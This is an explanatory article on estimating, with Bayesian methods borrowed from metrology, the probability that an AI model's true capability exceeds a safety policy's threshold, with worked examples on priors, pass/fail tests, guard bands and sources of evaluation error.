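# Bayesian probability that an AI model exceeds a capability threshold

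## Capability thresholds, scores and the case for a probability

A capability threshold is the level of some ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, at which an AI developer's own policy or a law requires further safeguards for a model. To learn whether a new model has reached that level, the developer runs an evaluation and usually compares the score with the threshold. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor combines the score with earlier knowledge about the model (how capable its predecessors were, how much computing power went into its training, how fast the field is moving) and reports the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the model's true capability lies above the threshold. One minus this probability is the conformance probability, a term from metrology, the science of measurement, for the chance that an item meets its specification.

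Thresholds of this kind are now common. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

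OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to the capability level a model is judged to have reached. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

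GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first. The framework's wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

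### A score of 57 against a threshold of 60

True capability is the value that an error-free evaluation would find. Nobody can observe it directly, so assessors rely on scores, which can differ from it. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company worried about contamination, the possibility that the model might have seen the test's material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two zero-days. The second result broadly supported the first, but it might not have. Even without contamination, a perfect score is a limited measure because two models of quite different ability can both reach it.

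Assessors express the possible gap between a model's score and its true capability as a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the true value around the estimate. On an invented capability scale with a threshold of 60 points, a new model scores 57 with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the score is the only evidence, the true capability has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 53 and 61, and a 95% chance of lying between 49 and 65. Both ranges include the threshold.

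To bring in earlier knowledge, the assessor needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new data arrive. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true capability set before anyone runs the evaluation. The likelihood is how probable the observed score would be for each possible true capability. In the example, a score of 57 is about three quarters as probable if the true capability is 60 as it would be if the true capability were 57, and about one seventh as probable if the true capability is 65. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every point on the scale, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution of the true capability given the score. The exceedance probability is the share of the posterior that lies above 60.

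A developer who only checks whether a score of 57 is below the threshold of 60 will pass the model, however precise the evaluation was. But the probability that the model's true score is above 60 depends on that precision. With negligible prior knowledge, it is about 0.1% if the standard uncertainty is 1 point, about 23% if it is 4 points, and about 38% if it is 10 points.

Simply comparing a score with the threshold also leaves out what people knew beforehand. Suppose two developers' new models both score 57 on an evaluation where the threshold is 60. One is a modest update to a model that was far below the threshold. The other used ten times the computing power of its predecessor, which was already just under 60. Hardly anyone would think the two new models equally likely to be above the threshold, but both pass because they scored below 60.

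### A method from metrology

Measurement scientists dealt with this problem long before AI developers faced it. The calculation comes from JCGM 106, an international guide that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organisations, wrote for testing laboratories, inspectors, regulators and others. The full text is available in the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide covers conformity assessment, which means deciding whether an item, such as a steel gauge block, meets a requirement. Nobody can observe the block's length directly, so an inspector infers it from a micrometer reading. A statement of conformity is therefore, in the committee's words, "always an inference, with some probability of being true".

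In one of the committee's examples, a police radar measures speed with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured value, and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, officers should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. They put the margin above the limit to avoid punishing drivers who kept to it. With a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is probably to pass a model that is over the threshold, so a cautious margin would go below the threshold.

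The committee does not condemn the bare comparison, which it calls simple acceptance, but it warns that the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% when the measured value lies very near the limit. (On the invented scale, a model that scored 59.9 would pass with about a 49% chance of being over the threshold, again assuming no earlier knowledge.) Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because the producer and the user of the measurement agree to share the consequences of errors. They usually also require the measurement uncertainty to be acceptably small. It is hard to see such an agreement in the case of an AI model, because much of the harm from a false pass would fall on people who never agreed to share the risk.

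The committee wrote its procedures for items whose relevant property can be described by a single scalar quantity, meaning one number on one scale. The definition of that quantity must be precise enough to give it "an essentially unique true value". There must also be a stated limit, and the measurement must yield something like an estimate with an uncertainty. A rule that waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre easily meets these conditions. AI capabilities meet them less easily, and some of the conditions are harder to meet than others.

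The requirement of a single scalar is an obvious difficulty, because it is harder to find a number that tracks the dangerous ability than to find just any number for a model. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity consists of two descriptions joined by "or", and each covers many kinds of target. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to the metrologists' picture, with industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI described perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes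 that laboratories can hardly compare their values with one another and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published either.

Assuming that a model has a single true capability value is, if anything, a worse problem. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect a special access programme, Daybreak Blue, and not the default version of the product. The same model therefore has at least two levels of capability, depending on what its safeguards allow. Capability also depends on the user. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain that companies often don't make clear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a novice or an expert. The question "is this model above 60?" has no definite answer until an assessor specifies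 the tools, the access and the user, and the probability then holds only for that configuration.

Stated limits are easier to fix. Jackson and colleagues criticise qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies leave undefined, but policy writers could replace these words. The committee also assumes that whoever takes the measurement has already corrected for every recognised systematic effect. That is a large assumption in AI evaluation, because tests often fail to draw out everything a model can do.

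The prior also matters more in an AI evaluation than in a typical inspection. In a typical inspection, the instrument is so much more accurate than the inspector's earlier knowledge that the prior hardly affects the result, and OIML's guide often treats it as negligible. When an evaluation has an error of 4 points and the model is 3 points from the threshold, the prior can affect the result considerably.

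### Verbal judgements and the proposal for Bayesian networks

In practice, developers have mostly expressed these judgements in words. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it believed that Astra did meet the threshold. It had more benchmark results by then, and experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. Neither the 7 August announcement nor the 1 September one gives a probability for the judgement.

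"Cannot rule out" is compatible with an exceedance probability of 5% and with one of 60%. It also fits the model that scored 57, which passes the bare comparison despite its 23% probability. OpenAI acted on the phrase by tightening its security controls and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This amounts to treating a model as Critical once the chance that it exceeds the threshold is no longer negligible, which seems a sensible precaution. But an outsider cannot tell the highest probability OpenAI would count as negligible, or whether it used the same cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it rated High.

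An assessor who has never measured an evaluation's error has to guess it, whether they report a probability or a verbal verdict. A figure such as 23% looks more exact than the evidence behind it, which is a reason to prefer words, but nobody can check the guess behind a verbal verdict.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published by January 2026 and found that they "generally lack explicit probabilistic measures". Some thresholds do contain numbers. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. But these numbers define the thresholds and don't give the probability that a particular model exceeds them. The review covers only companies and cyber risks, so it doesn't show whether any government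 institute or regulator publishes such a probability, or whether any company does so for biological risks.

Some work in AI safety uses a different probability, that of a system causing a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a structured argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, with an estimated probability below some limit, for example 0.1%. OpenAI now includes safety cases in its procedures, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the probability of a catastrophe depends on safeguards and on the people using the model as well as on capability. A model can almost certainly be above a capability threshold and still be safe to release in its developer's view, as OpenAI claims is the case for Astra.

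Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to add probabilities to cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the state of the first changes the probabilities for the second. Variables with no incoming arrows are given prior probabilities, based on data where available and otherwise on expert estimates, each of which is treated as a small dataset. When there is new evidence, such as a better benchmark result, an algorithm recalculates the probabilities throughout the network, including the probability that the AI model has crossed the threshold.

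Their worked example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The sketch links factors including the model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. One experiment they cite provides evidence on both attack and defence. People clicked the links in automated, personalised messages 54% of the time, the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. An AI model also detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

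The networks in the paper are only illustrations, though, and the paper acknowledges several limitations. There are no objective data for validating a threshold for intolerable risk. Experts often disagree about how severe the threats are, and industry reports may exaggerate them. Most seriously, there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

That last gap matters just as much for the simpler calculation with 57 and 60, which is in effect the smallest possible Bayesian network, with two variables and one arrow from true capability to score. The assessor still has to say how probable each score is for each true capability. With this network, the assessor doesn't have to model attackers, victims and email filters, but can only answer the narrower question of whether the AI model is above the threshold.

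## Calculating the probability that a model exceeds the threshold

The exceedance probability comes from Bayes' theorem, which OIML writes as a single formula. For a true capability t and a score s, it is:

posterior(t) = C × prior(t) × likelihood(s, given t)

The constant C makes the posterior add up to one. Capability can take any value on the scale, so the posterior is a curve, and the exceedance probability is the area under that curve to the right of the threshold (an integral).

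The model's score of 57 has a standard uncertainty of 4 points. If the assessor had expected a capability of about 50, with a standard deviation of 6, then before the test a true capability of 55 was 5.2 times as probable as one of 62. A score of 57 is also 1.9 times as likely from a model at 55 as from a model at 62. Multiplying the two ratios shows that, after the test, 55 is about ten times as probable as 62. The full calculation applies the same method to all possible capability values at once.

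If the prior and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions, the posterior is normal too, and two formulas from an annex to OIML's guide replace the point-by-point work. With u₀ for the standard deviation of the prior and u for the standard uncertainty of the evaluation, they are:

posterior mean = (prior mean / u₀² + score / u²) ÷ (1/u₀² + 1/u²)

posterior uncertainty = 1 ÷ √(1/u₀² + 1/u²)

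The posterior mean averages the prior mean and the score, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its uncertainty). An evaluation with half the prior's uncertainty therefore gets four times the prior's weight. The posterior uncertainty is always smaller than both u₀ and u because it reflects both sources of evidence. It doesn't depend on the score or the prior mean, so the assessor is equally sure of the result whether the two agree or differ by 40 points.

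### One score, three priors

The prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6, so its variance is 36. The evaluation has a variance of 16. These variances give the score 69% of the weight and the prior 31%. The posterior has a mean of 54.8 and a standard deviation of 3.3. The threshold of 60 is 1.55 standard deviations above that mean, so under a normal distribution the probability that the model exceeds it is about 6%.

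A flat prior treats every capability level as equally probable beforehand. It is not strictly a probability distribution, because it cannot add up to one on an unbounded scale, but it can be treated as the limit of wider and wider priors. The posterior is then centred on the score, with the evaluation's uncertainty of 4 points, and the exceedance probability is 23%, the same as when the score is the only evidence. With a prior mean of 62 and the same standard deviation of 6, the probability is 33%.

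| Prior | Probability above 60 before the evaluation | Posterior mean | Posterior uncertainty | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 6 | 5% | 54.8 | 3.3 | 6% |
| Flat | not defined | 57 | 4 | 23% |
| Mean 62, standard deviation 6 | 63% | 58.5 | 3.3 | 33% |

Of the two developers' models that both scored 57, the modest update could have the prior centred on 50 and the much larger successor the prior centred on 62. The score raised the update's probability of exceeding the threshold slightly, from 5% to 6%, because 57 was higher than the assessor had expected. It roughly halved the successor's, from 63% to 33%. Because the same score can lead to such different probabilities, the priors need to be accurate, and an assessor would have to base them on evidence such as the results of predecessor models or trends in training compute.

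These percentages are degrees of belief, and they hold only if the prior and the 4-point uncertainty are sound. Nobody has followed a hundred models with such results to see whether six of them were above the threshold. Jackson and colleagues similarly caution that the distributions in their networks express structured expert judgement about plausible ranges, not calibrated frequencies.

Regulators in other fields accept conclusions that rest partly on a prior. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from recurring. The trial's primary analysis formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial of Rebyota, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

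### Tests that a model passes or fails

Many AI evaluations return a count of solved tasks. Suppose a policy sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on some kind of task, and a model solves 8 out of 20. The true capability here is the model's success rate on an unlimited supply of such tasks. This rate must lie between 0 and 1, so a normal distribution, which is unbounded, can fit it badly.

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), who adapt the metrologists' method to factory products that are either good or defective, use the Beta distribution instead. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with parameters a and b. Its height at a rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean is a / (a + b). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every success rate is equally probable. Beta(3,7) has a single hump and a mean of 30%. Increasing a and b in proportion narrows the curve without changing its mean.

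The Beta distribution is convenient because it has the same algebraic form as the likelihood. If the tasks are independent, the probability of solving y tasks out of n is proportional to p^y (1 − p)^(n − y). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the assessor can update a Beta(a, b) prior by adding the number of solved tasks to a and the number of failed tasks to b, which gives a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior. A spreadsheet can then calculate the area under the posterior above 50%.

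With the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), the model that solved 8 of 20 tasks has a Beta(9,13) posterior and a 19% probability of a true success rate above 50%. With a Beta(3,7) prior the posterior is Beta(11,19) and the probability is 7%. The parameters behave like counts, so a Beta(3,7) prior is worth ten earlier tasks of which the model solved three. (By the same count, even the uniform prior is worth two tasks, one solved and one failed.)

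A model's score can be better than expected and still lower the probability that it exceeds the threshold. In the second case, the Beta(3,7) prior gives a 9% probability of exceeding 50%. The model then solves 40% of its 20 tasks, more than the expected 30%, and the probability falls to 7%. The new results raise the mean from 30% to 37%, but they also narrow the distribution, which has a larger effect on the probability.

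Some evaluators would treat the observed 40% as normally distributed instead of using the Beta distribution. They would rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 8 of 20 tasks solved, the normal approximation gives 18%, close to the 19% from the uniform prior. But it fails badly when a model solves nothing, which is a common result for dangerous tasks. If the threshold were a 10% success rate and the model solved none of 20 tasks, the usual formula would give an uncertainty of zero and therefore an exceedance probability of zero, while the uniform prior would give 11%.

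The simple counting rule also assumes that the tasks are independent. If five of the 20 tasks involve the same piece of software, a model that solves one may well solve the rest, so the results provide less information than 20 independent tasks would. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* handles such groups with a more complex statistical model, which has no simple formula for the posterior. Instead, a computer draws 10,000 possible success rates from the prior, weights each by how probable it makes the observed results, and resamples from them according to those weights. An assessor would then estimate the probability that the model exceeds the threshold as the share of the final draws above it.

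For evaluations that give partial credit, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, such as solved, half solved and failed. The posterior mean still has a simple formula, and the assessor can include evidence from earlier tests where justified.

### How much the prior counts

With normal distributions, the prior's weight relative to the evaluation is the evaluation's variance divided by the prior's variance. In the running example this is 16/36, so the prior counts about 0.44 times as much as the evaluation. In the pass/fail case, the Beta(3,7) prior is equivalent to ten tasks and the evaluation has 20, so the prior counts half as much as the evaluation.

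The weight depends on the evaluation as much as on the prior. Here is the same score of 57, with the same three priors, for evaluations of different precision:

| Standard uncertainty of the evaluation | Weight of a prior with standard deviation 6, in evaluations | Prior mean 50 | Flat prior | Prior mean 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 0.11 | 3% | 7% | 9% |
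| 4 points | 0.44 | 6% | 23% | 33% |
| 10 points | 2.8 | 6% | 38% | 55% |

The choice among these priors hardly matters when the uncertainty is 1 point. At 10 points, the prior largely determines the result, and the model with the higher prior is more likely than not to be above the threshold even though it scored below it. An assessor who wants to rely less on a prior can therefore pay for a better evaluation. Four evaluations with independent errors and an average score of 57 would reduce the uncertainty from 4 points to 2, and the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities from 27 percentage points to about 7. Averaging would not remove an error caused by a flaw that all four evaluations share.

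At the far end of this range, the measurement provides almost no information about the thing measured. OIML gives the example of a laboratory that checks an instrument against a reference standard whose value it already knows very precisely. The reading shows the instrument's error but doesn't change what the laboratory knows about the standard. Similarly, running a new benchmark on an old, thoroughly studied AI model would mostly provide information about the benchmark.

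The ratio can understate the prior's influence when the requirement concerns rare events. Göb and colleagues consider a batch of 1,200 items that must not contain any defects. An inspector checks 315 items and finds no defects. By their formula, the probability that the other 885 are also free of defects is about 26% under the uniform prior and about 75% under their most favourable prior, which expects 0.3% of items to be defective. That prior has only a quarter of the sample's weight, but it strongly affects the result because 315 clean items are weak evidence about whether there is a defective item among the rest. A capability threshold that a model crosses by succeeding once in a thousand attempts would raise the same difficulty.

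### From a probability to a verdict

To decide whether an exceedance probability of 6% is low enough for the model to pass, someone has to set a limit, such as 5%, and pass only models whose probability is no higher. At that limit, the model that scored 57 fails under all three priors. At 10% it passes only with the prior centred on 50, and at 25% it also passes with the flat prior. It passes under all three priors only if the limit is above 33%.

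Bayes' theorem does not determine which limit to use. OIML calls the choice of acceptance limits one of the "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of error. The simplest way to choose a limit is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If wrongly passing a model is k times as bad as wrongly holding one back, a limit of 1 / (1 + k) minimises the expected loss. A limit of 5% therefore implies that wrongly passing a model is 19 times as bad, and a limit of 25% implies that it is three times as bad. Few people could defend an exact value of k for a cyber-capable AI model, but a developer that publishes a limit makes its view of k public, so others can dispute it.

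The developer should set the limit before anyone sees the score. Otherwise, if the result were 6%, it could choose the verdict by setting the limit at 5% or 10%. The FDA expects trial designers to specify their criteria for success in advance, and *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) counts explicit success criteria among the draft's central demands.

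A rule can also have more than two outcomes. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, describes a pressure test in which items pass up to 120 kilopascals, fail above 130 and are retested in between. An AI developer could likewise pass models with less than a 5% probability of exceeding the threshold, apply the full safeguards above 50% and test further in between, though it would need to say which safeguards apply during that testing.

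### When the calculation reduces to a margin

With a flat prior, this method is equivalent to lowering the pass mark. The exceedance probability then depends only on the score's distance below the threshold divided by its uncertainty, and it is 5% when that ratio is 1.645. With an uncertainty of 4 points, the margin for a 5% limit is 6.6 points, so a model passes if it scores 53.4 or less. Metrologists call this margin a guard band. UKAS lists the factors for other limits. On the invented scale, they give pass marks of 54.9 for a 10% limit, 50.7 for 1% and 47.6 for 0.1%.

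A developer that always uses a flat prior could therefore publish the lower pass mark instead of applying Bayes' theorem and reach the same verdicts. A fixed pass mark is easy to check and leaves no prior to argue over, but it applies the same standard to models with different histories. With a limit of 5%, the pass mark is 56.5 for the prior centred on 50 and 51.2 for the prior centred on 62, so the choice between these two priors changes the pass mark by about five points.

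UKAS points out that if the uncertainty differs from one measurement to the next, a laboratory can't set the acceptance limit in advance and has to calculate the probability case by case. This will often apply to pass/fail evaluations, whose precision depends on the number of tasks. With a uniform prior, a 50% threshold and a 5% limit on the probability of exceeding it, a model passes a 20-task test if it solves at most 6 tasks (30%), but can solve up to 88 (44%) on a 200-task test.

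The margin also has to grow if the uncertainty is only a rough estimate. Suppose the figure of 4 points comes from the scatter of just four trial runs. Metrologists would then replace the normal distribution with the t-distribution, which has thicker tails. The flat-prior probability for a score of 57 rises only from 23% to 25%. The margin for a 5% limit grows much more, because strict limits depend on the tails of the distribution, which assessors know least about. The factor rises from 1.645 to 2.35, and the pass mark drops to 50.6.

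Outsiders can run the calculation backwards to find the uncertainty it assumed. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, consider a certificate that states a tolerance of ±2, an acceptance range of ±1.5 and a conformance probability of at least 97%. The normal distribution gives a factor of 1.88 for 97%, so the uncertainty must be the 0.5 gap between the two limits divided by 1.88, or about 0.27. Similarly, a developer that published a threshold of 60, a pass mark of 53.4 and a limit of 5% would reveal that it believed its evaluation was accurate to about 4 points, and critics could ask for evidence of that accuracy.

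Simply comparing a result with the threshold doesn't show how likely the item is to conform, because the pass mark is the threshold itself and there is no margin from which to infer that probability. In an example from UKAS, an item that must lie within ±1 measures 0.5 and passes, but with an uncertainty of 10 the probability that it conforms is only 8%.

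## How much an evaluation score says about true capability

So far the 4-point uncertainty has been an assumption. Working out the likelihood for a real model requires a list of everything that can make a score differ from the true capability. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluation contains only some of the tasks that matter, usually from a few families. Graders make mistakes. An evaluation can also err in the same direction every time, for instance because the testers gave the model poor tools.

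### Runs, tasks and families of tasks

METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run the agent six times on each task and fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures across task lengths. Six runs on one task provide less information than single runs on six separate tasks would, because the agent often gets the same result each time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed about a third every time.

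Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can produce very misleading probabilities. Suppose the model that solved 8 of 20 tasks gets ten attempts at each and solves the same 8 every time. It has now succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts. If the assessor treats these as independent, the uniform prior gives a 0.2% probability that the true success rate is above 50%. But the repeats have added almost no information, so the probability should still be about 19%.

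How much repeated runs help depends on the test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of questions on which AI models scored roughly 83% on average. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other of questions about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator with money for more data should therefore favour adding new table questions and repeating runs of the logic questions.

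Differences between families of tasks can be much larger. METR (2026) found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports newer METR measurements, which include tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

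If these sources of error are independent and the evaluation is balanced, their variances add up:

u² = V(families) / F + V(tasks) / T + V(runs) / (T × R)

Here F is the number of families, T the total number of tasks and R the number of runs per task. Each V is the variance at one level: between families, between tasks of the same family, and between runs of the same task. In the running example u² is 16. Suppose 9 of this comes from the choice of families, 6 from the choice of tasks and 1 from the runs. Doubling the runs per task reduces the uncertainty only from 4 points to 3.9. Doubling the tasks within the same families reduces it to 3.5, and doubling the families, with as many tasks in each, reduces it to 2.8. With a flat prior, the exceedance probability for a score of 57 would fall from 23% to 22%, 20% and 14% respectively. The most effective option is also likely to be the most expensive,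 since someone has to write the new tasks.

### Estimating the errors with a hierarchical model

Evaluators rarely know these variances beforehand. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates them from the same data as the capability itself. It models the number of correct answers on a benchmark with a binomial distribution and converts the success rate into log-odds, which have no upper or lower bound. Each benchmark's log-odds come from a normal distribution around the value for its domain, such as coding. The domain values vary around an overall value for the AI model, and the AI models vary around a common mean. The spread at each level is also unknown and has its own prior.

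Because the levels are connected, a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. This "partial pooling" matters most where data are scarce. The exceedance probability is again the share of posterior draws above the threshold.

In the first trial, Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimated a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Within each domain, simple averaging gives nearly the same results when its error bars are converted to 95% intervals, about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues report much narrower intervals for simple averaging, but they compare the 95% intervals from HiBayES with bars of one standard error, which are only about half as wide as 95% intervals.

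They differ a lot on overall performance. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, and the standard error is only half a percentage point. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two domains, at about two thirds, with an interval that stretches across both. If a policy set its threshold at 70% overall, simple averaging would make the model almost certainly above it, while HiBayES would leave the matter open. The wide interval seems more honest, since two domains are a tiny sample of what a model can do. (An evaluator who cared only about this exact mix of questions could reasonably use the 78%.)

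A second trial compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks behind these figures, and HiBayES gave much the same differences as ordinary significance tests. The third used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. The four models produced 11,650 results, but on most tasks a model again either passed every repeat or failed every one. Luettgau and colleagues therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. UK AISI's *HiBayES* reports that this version fitted the data better than a plain binomial one.

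### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The two ways of computing an overall figure measure different things. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all the possible questions from which the test's questions were sampled. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three popular benchmarks and found that the two quantities need different calculations. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

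Before calculating any probability, an assessor has to decide whether "true capability" means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The earlier model that always solves the same 8 of 20 tasks has a benchmark accuracy of 40%, with practically no uncertainty, so the probability that it exceeds a 50% threshold is close to zero. Its generalized accuracy could well be higher, and the probability that this exceeds the same threshold is 19%. Both calculations are correct, and both use the same score.

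Most capability thresholds describe an ability, such as attacking hardened computer systems, so generalized accuracy fits them better than benchmark accuracy does. Benchmark accuracy would fit a rule that set a maximum score on a particular test. But even generalized accuracy covers only questions *similar* to those in the test. If every task in the test has clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer, the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how well the agent would do messier work.

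Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which separate differences between questions from differences between runs. These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Graders introduce another kind of error, especially when they are language models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that such judges tend to favour longer or more confident answers. Grading more answers with the same judge makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias. High agreement with human graders doesn't solve the problem either. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest when the judge and humans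 agreed almost perfectly.

Arawjo proposes having people grade a random subset of the answers, estimating the judge's average error from it and correcting the result. Suppose a judge passes 50 of 100 answers. On a further 25 answers that people also grade, it passes 3 that they reject and makes no other mistakes. The corrected success rate is 38%. Its standard uncertainty is about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the uncorrected rate, because 25 human grades give only a rough estimate of the judge's bias.

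Evaluators can't always measure a bias like this. *Bayesian conformity assessment in presence of systematic measurement errors* (Carobbi and Pennecchi, 2016) shows how to include an unknown bias in the likelihood. Its examples come from industrial testing, where an imperfectly calibrated instrument adds the same error to every reading. For each possible value of the error, the assessor subtracts that value from all the readings and calculates how probable the corrected readings would be. The likelihood is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each error is.

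If all the distributions are normal, the variance of the average of n readings is σ²/n + uₑ², where σ is the random scatter of a single reading and uₑ is the standard uncertainty of the shared error. More readings reduce the first term but not the second. With a random error of 4 points and a shared error of 3, the uncertainty is 5 points for one reading, 3.6 for the average of four, and 3.0 for the average of a hundred.

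Carobbi and Pennecchi calculate how far below a limit the average reading must be for an inspector to be 80% sure that at least 80% of values are below the limit. Without systematic error, the margin falls from 1.24 standard deviations of the readings to 0.95 when the inspector takes 100 readings instead of 10. When the systematic error is twice as large as the scatter, the margin falls only from 2.64 to 2.53. Assuming a different distribution for the systematic error then changes the margin more than the extra 90 readings do. If the error is equally likely to lie anywhere between two bounds, with the same standard deviation as before, the margin for 100 readings rises from 2.53 to 2.93.

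In AI evaluation, weak prompting or tooling is an obvious source of systematic error. METR tries to limit it by adjusting the agent's tools on a small set of practice tasks and checking that the model had a large enough budget of text. Suppose an assessor believes that such weaknesses lower scores by 3 points on average, with a standard uncertainty of 3. A score of 57 is then best explained by a true capability of 60, so the likelihood shifts up by 3 points, and its standard uncertainty grows from 4 points to 5. With a flat prior, the exceedance probability rises from 23% to 50%. With the prior centred on 50, it rises from 6% to 14%, and with the prior centred on 62, from 33% to 58%. The developer would have to lower the pass mark from 53.4 to 48.8 to keep the probability at 5% under a flat prior.

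The normal distribution is not strictly correct here, because it allows poor tools to raise a score. An exponential distribution with the same mean and spread rules that out and gives 48% instead of 50%, so the simplification makes little difference.

The "3 plus or minus 3" is hard to justify. An evaluator can test the same model under several conditions and estimate their effects. Luettgau and colleagues did this by varying the amount of reasoning allowed on GAIA, and found that more reasoning improved some models' results. But such an experiment measures only the settings tried, and a user may later find a better one. Errors that also affected earlier models' scores are a further problem for the prior.

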